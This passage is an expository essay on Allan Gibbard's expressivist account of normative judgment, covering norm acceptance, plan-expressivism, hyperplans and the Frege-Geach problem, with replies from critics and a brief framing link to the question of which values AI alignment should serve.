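# Allan Gibbard's expressivism and the question of which values an AI should be aligned with

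## What Gibbard says a normative judgment is

Allan Gibbard (born 1942) is an American philosopher, now emeritus at the University of Michigan, who works on ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of language. His best-known work in ethics is about normative judgments, which are judgments about what someone ought to do, believe or feel, or what it makes sense to do, believe or feel. He gave his account of them in the books *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) and *Thinking How to Live* (2003). Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the right aims, also deal with normative judgments when they ask which version of human values a system should serve.

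Gibbard asks what someone is doing when she thinks that it would be irrational to turn down a job, or wrong to cut an article out of a library's journal. This question comes before any question about which acts are right. Gibbard thinks that she is doing something closer to making up her mind than to forming a belief about how the world is, such as the belief that the library closes at six.

### Reporting an attitude and expressing one

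Normative realists believe there are facts about what we ought to do that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Anti-realists deny this. Subjectivism and expressivism are both anti-realist, and people often confuse them because both appeal to attitudes. Subjectivists hold that a person's own attitudes make things valuable or right for that person. Expressivists instead hold that normative sentences get their meaning from the non-descriptive states of mind they express, such as accepting a norm or having a plan.

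On the simplest kind of subjectivism, "Lying is wrong" works like the remark "I dislike this", made by a woman watching a play. On an expressivist view, it works more like a boo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* draws the contrast in much this way. The woman's remark is a report about herself, so it is false if she is actually enjoying the play. A boo can be insincere, but it cannot be false. If her neighbour answers "Well, I like it", he has not contradicted her report, since both reports can be true. But if she boos and he cheers, they are plainly on opposite sides.

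Gibbard told the interviewer Richard Marshall that he takes this pattern from A. J. Ayer, for whom "X is wrong" meant roughly "Boo for X!", though he rejects Ayer's particular version. He says the expressivist must also identify the state of mind the word expresses without calling it "believing that X is wrong", because that would explain nothing. Even early expressivists had trouble keeping to the pattern. In his reply to critics in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022), a volume of essays on his work edited by Billy Dunaway and David Plunkett, Gibbard recalls that C. L. Stevenson first glossed moral approval as "I like X", which reports the speaker's state of mind rather than expressing it.

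### The open question

Gibbard distinguishes normative judgments from descriptions for a reason that goes back to G. E. Moore, who argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) against every attempt to define "good" in naturalistic terms. Gibbard applies the argument to "ought". Suppose that "You ought to do it" meant "Doing it would maximize your happiness". Then "You ought to maximize your happiness" would only mean that maximizing your happiness would maximize your happiness, which nobody could sensibly deny. But people do sensibly deny that they ought to maximize their happiness. Someone can hold, as Gibbard said to Marshall, that one ought not to inflict torment even when it is in one's interest. Philosophers call this the open question argument, because whether to do the thing still seems an open question after one has granted the whole description. Moore's followers expect the same result from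 any other description.

The argument is only about meaning. Being what one ought to do might still *consist in* maximizing happiness, and at this level Gibbard does not object to a hedonist who thinks so. But she can't establish her view by defining "ought" in terms of happiness, because her opponents would then have no word for asking whether happiness is the thing to go for.

Gibbard calls it a complex question whether Moore's arguments can be made to work. A definition can be correct without being obvious, so a question may feel open to someone who hasn't yet recognized that the definition is correct. The argument also doesn't lead to expressivism on its own. Moore concluded that goodness is a non-natural property. Gibbard rejects that conclusion because he wants to explain normative thinking as a part of nature. On his account, the question stays open because describing a thing is a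 different activity from settling what to do about it. A reader who is comfortable with non-natural properties, or who distrusts the feeling of openness, need not accept this explanation.

### The theory of 1990

Ayer's account of moral judgment as booing is too crude, as one of Gibbard's own memories helps to show. When young men started to wear their hair long in the 1960s, he noticed that he disapproved, but when he asked himself whether anything was really wrong with long hair on men, he answered no. If "wrong" simply expressed disapproval, he would have had the state of mind the word expresses while sincerely declining to apply it. So the judgment must be something other than the feeling, and for Gibbard it is a verdict on whether the feeling makes sense.

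*Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* begins with the word "rational", which Gibbard applies to acts, beliefs and feelings and uses interchangeably with "makes sense" and "warranted". He explains what it is to judge an act rational, rather than what it is for an act to be rational. On his view, called norm-expressivism, to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it, and to call it irrational is to express acceptance of norms that forbid it. A norm is a rule that classifies acts, described in ordinary factual terms, as forbidden, permitted or required. A man who says that it makes sense to carry an umbrella under a black sky is expressing his acceptance of a rule of guarding against rain when rain is likely, not reporting that his rules allow umbrellas.

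The formula is a first approximation, because hardly anyone has a complete set of rules in mind. In Gibbard's fuller version, a judgment rules out certain combinations of facts and norms. He also uses this idea to deal with the Frege-Geach problem of what normative words mean inside "if", "not" and "or". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, points out that Gibbard sometimes uses "rational" for what norms permit and sometimes for what they recommend, though norms can permit something, such as skydiving, without recommending it.

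Gibbard explains moral wrongness in terms of rationality and two emotions, guilt and anger. He uses "moral" in a narrow sense concerned with duty and blame, and he borrows from John Stuart Mill the thought that to call an act wrong is to imply that somebody should suffer for it, if only in his own conscience. On Gibbard's first statement of the view, an act is morally wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty about it and for others to resent him, or be angry with him, for it. Given Gibbard's account of "rational", someone who says that it was wrong to cut the article out of the journal accepts norms on which it makes sense for the reader who did it to feel guilty and for everyone else to be angry. But a reader whom a librarian had mistakenly told that the journal was about to be thrown away may have done a wrong thing without being to blame. To allow for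 such cases, Gibbard ties wrongness to standards whose violation makes a person blameworthy unless he has an excuse.

Gibbard denies that guilt is just the feeling of having done wrong. If it were, his account would be circular. A person can be angry and think that the anger makes no sense, as he was in effect doing about the haircuts, so the emotion does not include the judgment that it makes sense. He identifies guilt by its typical causes and effects. It is typically caused by acts that are central cases of being at fault in one's own culture, shows in a guilty look, and moves people to apologize and make amends.

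Sinnott-Armstrong replies with the example of moral vegetarians who feel guilty after eating meat, even though eating meat is not a standard case of fault where they live, they need not look guilty, and they have nobody to apologize to. He thinks their feeling is guilt because they believe they did wrong. He also asks how anyone could tell a moral fault from a breach of etiquette, such as putting a fork on the wrong side of the plate, without already having the concept of a moral fault. The vegetarian objection seems weaker, since a feeling can be guilt even if it lacks some of guilt's usual marks. The etiquette objection is harder to answer, because Gibbard needs the list of central cases before he has the concept of morality required to write it.

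Gibbard later changed this part of the theory for another reason. Howard Nye, a contributor to the 2022 volume, objected that guilt and blame are feelings about an act already done, while people need the idea of wrongness most when they are still deciding. Gibbard accepted the objection, and in his 2022 reply he explains an act's wrongness by whether it is fitting to feel obligated beforehand not to do it.

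### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

The account so far depends on the phrase "accepting a norm", which Gibbard defines. People discuss situations that are not in front of them, such as what to do if the harvest fails or how to feel about a neighbour who broke his word. Gibbard calls this normative discussion. A person who accepts a norm is disposed to avow it in such discussion when she is speaking freely and the others are holding her to consistency. When a situation of the kind under discussion arises, her conclusions also tend to guide what she does, thinks and feels, which Gibbard calls normative governance. Acceptance is then "whatever psychic state, if any", gives rise to both the avowal and the guidance. Gibbard means the "if any" seriously, because whether human beings have such a state is a question for psychology.

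Gibbard contrasts accepting a norm with being in its grip. As Jonathan Birch summarizes the difference in an abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), acceptance depends on language and only humans have it, while dogs can also be in the grip of a norm. Birch suspects that being in the grip of a norm can be many things, from bare tendencies to act to quite sophisticated unconscious guidance.

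Gibbard's own example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram told his subjects that they were helping to test how people learn. The experimenter strapped a "learner", in fact an actor, into a chair in the next room and sat the subject at a fake shock generator. According to *Milgram's Studies*, an ethical and methodological assessment, the generator had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Santa Clara University's *Conscience and Authority* adds that the labels ran from "slight shock" to "danger--severe shock". The subject was to give a stronger shock for each wrong answer, and if he hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of the 40 subjects went up to 450 volts.

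On Gibbard's reading, a typical subject thinks it makes no sense to cooperate. The norms he accepts as weightiest, those against hurting people, forbid it. He cooperates anyway because he is in the grip of norms of going along with the person in charge. If that is right, a person can sincerely judge that he ought to stop and still press the next switch, so judging that one ought to do something must create only a tendency to do it, which other forces can overcome.

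Milgram's experiment does not prove Gibbard's reading of it. Milgram could count the switches his subjects pressed and see their distress, but neither shows which norms they accepted. A subject who had decided that science was worth a stranger's pain would have been acting on a norm he accepted, without the conflict Gibbard describes. The experiment works best as an illustration of that conflict, which most people will know from less extreme situations.

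Gibbard suggests that a state like acceptance evolved because it helps creatures coordinate. When a band of hunters divides a kill, many divisions would leave all of them better off than a fight, provided that everyone expects the same one. Creatures with language can settle such things ahead of time by talking through cases until they more or less agree. But the talk helps them only if it changes what they later do. So a tendency to move towards agreement, together with a tendency to act on what one has agreed to, would have benefited those who had both. Guilt and anger also support coordination, because anger threatens punishment and guilt helps to placate the angry.

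No one in this story detects a normative fact, which is why it is philosophically useful to Gibbard. It does not refute realism, since a realist can accept all of it and add that some of the norms people settled on are also correct. But the story explains how people came to think this way without appealing to the realist's facts. As biology, the story is conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes people as coming to both follow and enforce the norms they adopt, which helps keep a community's arrangements stable. That agrees with the end of Gibbard's story but leaves open whether discussion evolved for that purpose.

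### Two doubts about the special state

Sinnott-Armstrong questions how Gibbard connects accepting a norm with acting on it. A man might conclude, after discussion, that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities. If he is sure that he won't be caught or feel guilty, he may have no motivation to report it. If accepting a norm always involves being governed by it, Gibbard has to say that this man doesn't really accept the norm, which seems false. If avowing a norm without being governed by it is enough for acceptance, Gibbard has said nothing that a realist would dispute, since realists also expect people to avow what they believe. Sinnott-Armstrong finds similar problems elsewhere in the book and concludes that Gibbard solves some of expressivism's traditional problems only by abandoning expressivism.

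In a footnote, Sinnott-Armstrong mentions and sets aside a middle reading, on which acceptance is the state that normally produces both avowal and governance but sometimes fails to produce one of them. Gibbard needs this reading for the Milgram case anyway. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that a realist can say the same of normative beliefs, which also usually move people. He is right about that, and also right that Gibbard neglects mixed theories, on which "wrong" both expresses an attitude and describes something. Gibbard still differs from the realist because he explains the state of mind by its role in discussion and action, while the realist explains it by the fact it is about.

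In 1990 there was a further difference, because Gibbard also denied that normative judgments are true or false. He has since dropped the denial, and told Marshall that "Torture for fun is wrong" is as true as anything could be. The difference now lies almost entirely in the order of explanation, and Sinnott-Armstrong saw early that little else might distinguish the views.

Simon Blackburn, who is also an expressivist, questions this account in "Assessing Feelings", his essay in the 2022 volume. He agrees that people sometimes doubt the justice of their own reactions, as Gibbard did over the haircuts, but he doubts that explaining this requires a special state of norm acceptance. People have the same self-doubt about non-moral matters. Someone sees a cloth as brown and wonders whether the sodium light is affecting how it looks. A mother enjoys a play but suspects that it was dull and that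 she liked it only because her daughter was in it. Blackburn argues that in such cases people are checking whether others could rely on their reaction. They depend on one another's verdicts and lose standing when their own prove unreliable, so they learn to consider their feelings from a point of view that others could share. Desire, pride, shame and the imagined gaze of an impartial spectator, all of which David Hume and Adam Smith already had to work with, would then be enough to explain the self-doubt.

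Blackburn distinguishes thinking that a feeling is warranted from wanting to have it. He discusses Gibbard's example of someone whose outrage at bullying does no good and only depresses him. That person may wish he didn't feel outraged and still think that bullying deserves outrage.

Gibbard answers that Blackburn's explanation keeps using the notion it is meant to replace, which is warrant. Calling a desire "appropriate to its object", or a reaction "off", already invokes it. Where Blackburn does keep to Humean materials, Gibbard finds that they fail to capture warrant. People need not feel ashamed of every feeling they consider unwarranted. Blackburn also says that the right reasons are those a person can advance in a common pursuit of true judgment, but Gibbard points out that people can advance specious reasons too.

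These replies work well against a definition, but Blackburn may not be offering one. Gibbard imagines him answering that he has picked out a cluster of typical features, none of them true of warrant by the meaning of the word. Gibbard allows that this may be the best anyone can do. He also concedes that standard psychology contains no specifically normative state, that "reasonable bets may have to be against" one, and that his own attempt fails without good evidence for it. The 1990 theory therefore depends on evidence that psychology has not yet supplied.

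### From norms to plans

In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) sets out to explain a single notion of warrant. To call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted, and to call a claim credible is to say that believing it is. In 1990 he held that the state of mind behind such judgments was accepting a system of norms. From *Thinking How to Live* (2003) onward, he held that it was planning. A plan, in his sense, is a decision on what to do in a situation, including situations one will never be in. When he told Marshall that touching a hot stove tomorrow is not the thing to do, he was expressing a clear plan not to touch it. Judgments about other people work the same way. To think that a stranger ought to leave her job is to decide to leave, for the case of being in exactly her situation.

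Michael Bratman's work on planning prompted the change. One attraction is that planning is a familiar state, since anyone who decides tonight what to do in the morning is in it. Another is that thinking in terms of plans helps to keep track of the logic of normative thinking, because a fully coherent person plans to do whatever she is convinced she must do.

The word "plan" also caused problems. Gibbard wanted people to "plan" what to believe and how to feel, though nobody believes or feels at will. Ties were also awkward, since a traveller who thinks two trains equally good picks one, but her picking it is no part of her judgment that either would do. By his own account, he mostly gave up the word in later writing because it needed so many disclaimers, and wrote instead of what a person permits, requires or forbids herself. In Seth Yalcin's contribution to the 2022 volume, he finds the worry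 that this explanation looks empty if permitting oneself an act just is believing it permissible. Gibbard replies that the three states can be described without normative words, by their role as stages on the way to acting. A person who has forbidden herself every option but one takes the one that is left.

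## How to represent an ought-judgment as a plan and test an argument with it

*Thinking How to Live* rests on the thesis that thinking what one ought to do is thinking what to do. Gibbard first imagines that people use the phrase "the thing to do" only to express decisions, so that someone who says "Leaving is the thing to do" expresses her decision to leave and describes nothing. He works out how such language would work and what would follow from what in it. He argues only late in the book that the ordinary word "ought" works the same way. If people couldn't reason with the invented phrase, the thesis would fail, because people plainly do reason with "ought".

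### The Frege-Geach problem

Suppose a walker is planning a route for tomorrow that may cross an old footbridge. She reasons: "The bridge is safe. If the bridge is safe, I ought to cross it. So I ought to cross it." The argument is obviously valid, and an expressivist has to explain why.

When she draws the conclusion, she expresses a plan to cross. In the second premise, the same words come after "if", and she expresses no such plan. She could accept that premise, find out that half the planks are missing, and stay where she is. So if "I ought to cross" gets its meaning from the plan it expresses, it seems to mean one thing in the conclusion and something else, or nothing, in the premise. If its meaning does change, the argument doesn't prove its conclusion. Peter Geach raised this difficulty in the 1960s, drawing on Gottlob Frege's observation that a sentence can be part of a longer one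 without being asserted. The same problem arises with "not" and "or".

A realist can answer easily, since on her view the words describe the same supposed fact in both places. Gibbard needs something else that stays the same in both.

### Counting worlds and plans

Philosophers often represent a belief by the possible worlds it leaves open, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. Someone who believes that the library closes at six has ruled out every world in which it closes at another time. Gibbard adds plans to these worlds. A hyperplan is an imagined complete plan that specifies which of the available options are permitted in every situation anyone could be in. It always permits at least one. A world-hyperplan pair combines a possible world with a hyperplan, and the content of a judgment is the set of pairs it leaves open.

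A factual belief rules out pairs of a world and a hyperplan because of the world in them. Checking an ought-judgment against a pair takes both the world and the hyperplan because, as Yalcin explains in his 2022 essay, a hyperplan requires nothing until it is applied to a particular situation, and the world supplies that situation. Gibbard's 1990 book used the same method, with complete systems of norms in place of hyperplans.

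The bridge example is small enough that we can count every pair of a possible world and a hyperplan. The bridge is either safe or unsafe, and the walker can either cross or stay. Gibbard insists that a plan respond only to features the person can recognize in the situation. "Buy low, sell high" is not a plan, because nobody can tell when prices are low. So suppose the walker will see the state of the planks when she arrives. In each of the two situations, a hyperplan may permit only crossing, only staying, or both. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans, and pairing each with the two possible worlds gives 18 pairs.

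| Judgment | Pairs left where the bridge is safe | Pairs left where it is unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is safe | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| I ought to cross | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| If it is safe, I ought to cross | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| It is not so that I ought to cross | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| I ought to stay | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Either is permissible | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No view on any of this | 9 | 9 | 18 |

"I ought to cross" leaves 3 pairs in the safe world because the hyperplan must permit only crossing when the bridge is safe, but can include any of three options for the other situation. The conditional rules out only the 6 pairs in which the bridge is safe and the hyperplan does not require crossing.

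Someone who accepts both premises keeps only the pairs that both premises leave open. There are 3 of these, all with a safe bridge and a hyperplan that permits only crossing there. This makes the argument valid, because nobody can accept the premises and still leave open a pair in which crossing isn't required. The words "I ought to cross" contribute the same 6 pairs wherever they occur, and "if" combines those pairs with others.

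The table treats "if" more simply than English does. Gibbard says, for example, that "If the keys are on the shelf, they'll get lost" expresses high confidence that the keys will get lost, given that they are on the shelf. But the table does keep the feature that he calls crucial to a conditional's meaning in his 2009 lecture, which is that one ought not to accept the conditional and its "if" clause but reject its "then" clause.

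One can also ask whether this is validity in the ordinary sense, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Mark Schroeder, another contributor to the 2022 volume, argues that an expressivist can establish ordinary validity in two steps. First, she shows from the meanings of the words that every rational thinker is committed to accepting a claim such as "No argument of this form has true premises and an untrue conclusion". Second, since she is a rational thinker too, she should accept the claim and may then assert it.

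### Why permission conflicts with requirement

The table separates states of mind that a cruder expressivism, with disapproval as its only attitude, cannot distinguish. A walker who thinks crossing and staying are both fine disapproves of neither, and the same is true of a walker who hasn't thought about it. In Gibbard's model, thinking that both are fine leaves 6 pairs, while not having thought about it leaves all 18. "It is not so that I ought to cross" leaves 12, made up of the 6 on which she ought to stay and the 6 on which either will do.

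Critics object that Gibbard assumes what his model should explain. A plan to cross and a plan to stay conflict because nobody can carry out both. But a walker who permits herself to do either may well cross, which is just what a plan to cross calls for, so it is less clear why her state of mind is inconsistent with the judgment that she ought to cross. In the model, they are inconsistent because Gibbard defined hyperplans so that none both permits and forbids staying in the same situation. The critics want to know why the states of mind that the hyperplans represent should conflict as well.

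James Dreier (2006), in *Negation for expressivists*, collected problems of this kind and suggested a solution. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, argued that neither Dreier's attempt nor Gibbard's succeeds, and that expressivists had yet to explain why "Murdering is wrong" and "Murdering is not wrong" are inconsistent. He proposes giving the attitude two parts. To think murder wrong is to be *for* blaming people for it, and to think it not wrong is to be *for* not blaming them. These attitudes conflict as plans to cross and to stay do, because nobody can both blame people for murder and not blame them for it.

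Gibbard answers that disagreement is basic. His example is Buridan's ass, the proverbial donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay. A wiser ass would take one of them. She wouldn't disagree with an ass that took the other out of the same indifference, but she would disagree with one that rejected her bale as the worse choice. Gibbard thinks that planning by its nature includes this difference between rejecting an option and merely not taking it. He has no deeper explanation of why rejecting an option conflicts with permitting it, but he denies that his opponents are better off. They take the notion of truth for granted and explain disagreeing with a claim as accepting its negation, while he takes disagreement for granted and explains accepting the negation as disagreeing with the claim.

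The comparison is fair for logic in general, since every theory starts from something it leaves unexplained. It is less convincing for permission, about which Gibbard says least. His later account of permitting and forbidding as stages on the way to action helps a little. To forbid oneself to stay is to rule out staying as an option one might then pick, and to permit it is to keep that option, so one person can't do both at once. But this doesn't yet explain why two walkers disagree when one permits staying and the other forbids it.

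Some of Gibbard's critics think he has already answered the objections about embedded words. In *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Daskal (2009) holds that both Gibbard and Blackburn have done so, and raises a complaint about objectivity instead.

### What every planner is committed to

Gibbard uses the same apparatus to argue for a more ambitious conclusion, that every planner is committed to the view that some factual property settles what is okay to do, whatever she thinks that property is.

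*Is Gibbard a Realist?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2005) sets out the steps. A plan has to pick out situations and acts by their factual features, because a planner who can't tell two situations apart can't plan to treat them differently. Hera is an imagined goddess who has decided what to do in every possible situation. Each act she permits has a factual description, and in principle one could join all these descriptions with "or". The resulting description might be endlessly long, but it would still pick out a factual property, one that belongs to exactly the acts she considers okay.

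In the bridge example, a cautious hyperplan permits only crossing if the bridge is safe and only staying off if it isn't. For someone who accepts this hyperplan, an act is okay if and only if it has the property of being an act of either crossing a safe bridge or staying off an unsafe one. Each of the other eight hyperplans yields its own property in the same way.

An ordinary walker hasn't settled on one hyperplan. But she would agree that some factual property matches what is okay if she came to accept any hyperplan she could reach without changing her mind. Gibbard concludes that she is already committed to this. He doesn't conclude that all planners are committed to the same property, since Hera's may differ from everyone else's. He compares the case with water, which is H2O even though people can use the word "water" competently without knowing that. His conclusion fits Moore's open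 question argument because the factual property would settle what to do without giving the meaning of "ought".

The last step of the argument relies on what Gibbard's critic Adam Morton calls the principle of commitment. As Morton states it in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, a person is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every hyperstate she could reach without changing her mind. A hyperstate is a consistent state of mind with a belief on every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. "Without changing her mind" means she only adds beliefs and never comes to believe something she now denies.

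Morton argues that the principle is either false or too weak for Gibbard's purpose. He has no opinion on whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he knows it. If he fills in all his missing opinions and gives up nothing, he will have an opinion on this question and still believe that he has none. No real thinker could be like that. Suppose, then, that only the states of possible thinkers count as hyperstates. A thinker with an opinion on everything would notice that she had one, so in every hyperstate she would believe "My beliefs are complete." By the principle, Morton would be committed to believing now that his own beliefs are complete, which is absurd.

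If the odd states count too, the principle is true, but Gibbard's argument fails. A hyperstate could contain a verdict on every act and also the general belief that no factual property matches the verdicts. A person in that hyperstate would deny the claim that Gibbard says everyone would accept. Similarly, in arithmetic, a consistent set of sentences can include, for each number, a sentence attributing a certain property to it, and also the sentence that some number lacks that property.

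Gibbard could avoid these states by working only with world-hyperplan pairs. A pair isn't a list of sentences, so it can't contain a general sentence that conflicts with all the particular ones. The bridge example avoids the problem both because it uses such pairs and because it involves only four possible acts. But as Morton says, Gibbard would then need a stronger principle, on which a limited thinker is committed to whatever follows from infinitely many particular verdicts, even though she could never survey them all.

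Morton's closing point is less technical and perhaps more damaging. Many of our plans exist because of our limitations, as when someone sets an alarm because she knows she oversleeps. If we were less limited, we would make very different plans. So the decisions a person would make if she had settled every question may be a poor guide to what she should think and do with the limitations she has.

### Weakness of will

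Suppose the walker reaches the bridge, sees that it is sound, and says she ought to cross, but stays on the bank because heights frighten her. If judging that she ought to cross is planning to cross, does she really make that judgment?

Schroeter and Schroeter think Gibbard's account fails the open question test he applies to naturalistic definitions. A competent speaker can think, without confusion, that someone might judge an act right without planning to do it. Many philosophers treat this as a platitude, since it amounts to saying that weakness of will is possible.

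Gibbard accepts the consequence in a qualified form. If someone believes with every relevant part of her mind that she ought to defy a bully right now, and she can, then she does. If she doesn't, the part of her that caused the failure never accepted the plan, so part of her doesn't really think she ought to. Yalcin suggests that the model could represent such a divided person with two separate sets of pairs. He compares her to people whose beliefs don't fit together because they keep them in separate compartments, who are also a problem for possible-worlds models of ordinary belief.

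This reply protects the thesis from every counterexample, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Whenever someone fails to act on her judgment, Gibbard can infer from the failure alone that part of her dissents. His 1990 account seems better on this point, because there he traced the Milgram subjects' failure to stop to their being in the grip of a norm, which is different from making a judgment. Fear may likewise keep the walker on the bank without any part of her thinking it permissible to stay there.

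### When two oughts collide

Planning what to do if you were someone else helps Gibbard with an example from Shea's *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, though such planning looks artificial. Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt at the weekend, but he has booked a luxury getaway and won't visit her. The nursing home allows her only one visitor. Bob should visit, and since he won't, his sister Ann should. Both judgments seem right, although Ann and Bob can't both visit.

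Alisabeth Ayars, another expressivist, holds that "Bob should visit" expresses a decision *that Bob visit*. On her view, anyone who makes both judgments is incoherent, because they have made two decisions that can't both succeed. Gibbard avoids this result because he treats one judgment as a plan for being in Bob's position and the other as a plan for being in Ann's, and nobody is ever in both positions.

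Shea's second case is harder for him. Claire's uncle is in hospital. She could drive there and visit him, which would be best, or stay at home and telephone, but she can't do both. Whenever she sets out for the hospital, she ends up having a massage at the spa next door. She can walk past the spa, but predictably won't.

Possibilists and actualists agree that Claire ought to drive over and visit her uncle, but they disagree about whether she also ought to stay at home and call him. Possibilists say no, because a person ought to take the best course open to her, and that is the visit. Actualists say yes, because if she didn't stay and call, she would in fact go for a massage and her uncle would have no company. Actualists therefore accept two oughts that Claire can't satisfy together. In Gibbard's model, no pair of a world and a hyperplan makes both true, since a hyperplan that requires the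 visit forbids the call. On this model, then, actualists contradict themselves, though they seem only to have taken a side in an ethical dispute.

Shea considers a version of the theory that makes each plan relative to a set of options. One set includes the visit and the other leaves it out, so the two judgments are consistent. But she points out that expressivists would still have to choose between a version that allows actualism and one that excludes it. Dividing the afternoon into smaller choices wouldn't avoid this. A hyperplan could have Claire stay at home now but go in if she ever finds herself at the hospital door. But it would then no longer represent the judgment that she ought now to drive over and visit, which both sides accept.

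Shea raises another problem, about what people ought to do jointly. If the nursing home dropped its limit and the aunt liked company, someone might judge that Ann and Bob should both be there, meaning this as a single verdict about the pair. The natural way to extend Gibbard's account would treat this judgment as a plan for what to do if one were both Ann and Bob, but there is no such thing as being two people at once.

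### Yalcin's proposal

Yalcin begins with a puzzle about learning. Holmes thinks he ought to pack, because he might still catch his train. He also thinks that if it's too late for the train, he needn't pack. Then he learns that it is too late, and concludes that he needn't pack. He seems only to have gained a fact, without changing his view of what to do in which circumstances. But in Gibbard's model, learning a fact only removes pairs from Holmes's list. If every pair on the list requires packing, so does every pair that remains. So the model can represent his new judgment only by replacing the list.

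Yalcin solves this by making hyperplans respond to bodies of information instead of single worlds. He represents Holmes by two separate sets, one for what Holmes takes the facts to be and one for his hyperplans. The hyperplans stay the same throughout, requiring packing given the old information but not given the new.

In his 2022 reply, Gibbard agrees that hyperplans might as well respond to a person's subjective predicament, and that two separate sets are enough to represent Holmes's own judgment that he ought to pack. But he denies that they are enough for Watson's judgment about Holmes, which depends on the combinations of information and hyperplans that Watson allows. He says he can't see why the example requires anything more.

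Yalcin thinks it does, because conditional thoughts involve bodies of information that nobody could have as his own beliefs. To consider what to do if it's too late, Holmes adds "It's too late" to his current beliefs, which include the belief that he thinks he might catch the train. The combined information describes a man who doesn't realize that it's too late, so nobody could believe all of it without being wrong about himself. Gibbard explains a hyperplan as the state of mind of a fully decided planner, and no planner could have this information as his beliefs.

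Yalcin would therefore keep the hyperplans and drop Gibbard's explanation of them. He no longer treats possibilities as complete states of mind, or disagreement as basic. He also gives up the claim that normative judgment is planning, partly because someone can decide to take one of two equally good trains without judging that she ought to take that one. He treats normative judgment as a separate state of mind, which hyperplans help to describe. Yalcin still counts this as expressivism because he explains what it is to think that Holmes ought to pack, rather than what the world is like when Holmes ought to pack, and his explanation mentions no normative facts. Gibbard continues to hold that believing one must pack is the same thing as requiring it of oneself.

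Dropping the explanation doesn't remove the objection about negation. Yalcin can say that "I ought to cross" conflicts with "Either is permissible" because no world-hyperplan pair fits both. For ordinary beliefs, this kind of explanation works because there is one actual world, and two beliefs with no world in common can't both be right about it. But Yalcin says there is no "actual hyperplan" for a normative judgment to get right, so he needs some other reason why two judgments with no pair in common conflict, perhaps one based on how such judgments guide action. He claims only that his view does no worse than Gibbard's at explaining such conflicts, and on this objection that seems correct.

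## How to tell a mistaken judgment from a merely different one

If no hyperplan is the actual one, as Yalcin says, it is unclear what a normative judgment could get wrong. People's plans often differ without anyone being mistaken. Gibbard can't stand asparagus, for example, and his wife loves it. But he thinks that torturing people for amusement is wrong, and he doesn't consider this a matter of taste. A realist could say that there is a fact about torture and none about asparagus, but Gibbard has to find the difference in the planning itself.

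### Planning for being someone else

Gibbard tells a mistaken judgment from a merely different one by asking how to act or feel in the case of being the other person, tastes included. In his 2022 replies to critics, he says that for the case of being his wife he settles on loving asparagus, as she does, so they agree about that case. For the case of being someone who delights in torture, he demands a change, while the torturer plans to carry on. Gibbard calls this conflict between plans for the same situation disagreement in plan. The idea comes from Stevenson, who spoke of disagreement in attitude.

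Daskal explains why the plan has to cover being the other person. Suppose his throat is dry, and Jeremy plans to take a drink if in his position, while Alice plans not to. If each were planning only for themselves in that position, they would be planning for two different situations and might agree about both. They disagree only if both are planning for being Daskal.

By the end of *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard no longer thinks that conflicting plans are enough for disagreement. According to Schroeter and Schroeter, he says that people can treat such a conflict either as a disagreement or as a mere personal difference. To treat it as a disagreement, they must not dismiss each other's judgments simply for being someone else's. Suppose that Hera plans for pleasure in every situation and Zeus plans for glory. Hera may discount Zeus's judgment if she can say what is wrong with it, for instance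 that his attachment to glory keeps him from seeing what is worth having. Zeus may likewise say that Hera reasons badly. Gibbard counts them as disagreeing even if neither ever persuades the other.

### Reasonable and wrong

Hera would probably like a reason to think she is the better judge. In 1990 Gibbard addressed this kind of question with higher-order norms, which are norms about what norms to accept and whose judgment to trust. Some, which he calls norms of rationale, recommend accepting a norm because of what people achieve by accepting it, such as a sense of meaning in life. Others, which he calls norms of warrant, recommend a way of arriving at norms, such as accepting whatever survives reflection and discussion.

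A person who has norms for how to live and norms for which norms to accept can think that someone else reached a view in the right way and is still wrong. Gibbard imagines Greeks who believe in developing human capacities and also believe that a community should think for itself. The neighbouring Scythians think for themselves and become hedonists, which for them means living in peace. The Greeks think the Scythians would develop their capacities best by being warlike, so they hold that the Scythians are right to accept norms of peace but ought to choose war.

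Daskal replies that the Greeks' two demands are inconsistent. If war is what perfects Scythians, the Greeks have no reason to want them to think their way to pacifism, and if thinking for themselves is what perfects them, the Greeks should drop the demand for war. This seems too quick, because thinking for oneself could be the best way to form norms, given what it does for the thinker, while fighting is still the best thing to do afterwards. Daskal would still object, because he thinks it makes no sense to keep a plan and do something else, even when planning has benefits of its own.

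### Truth without facts

In 2003, Gibbard uses a thin notion of truth, on which to call a judgment true is to agree with it and to call it false is to disagree. This is a standard tool of quasi-realism, Blackburn's name for the project of justifying talk of normative truth, fact and error from an expressivist starting point. Zeus approves of seeking glory, but Hera rejects it even for the case of being Zeus and approving of it. She therefore calls his judgment false, and can say that thinking an act right doesn't make it right.

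Gibbard has since added the condition that a claim is fully true or false only if someone with a view on everything would have to agree or disagree with it. "Perhaps the keys are on the shelf" fails this test. A person who is still looking can properly say it even if the keys are elsewhere, but someone who knew everything would not accept it. "Torture is wrong" passes, because a planner who had decided what to do in every situation would agree or disagree. Gibbard has also stopped calling normative truths facts, since he thinks the word is often used as a rhetorical bludgeon. He would keep "fact" for what belongs on a newspaper's news pages rather than its opinion page.

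### Which conditions are ideal

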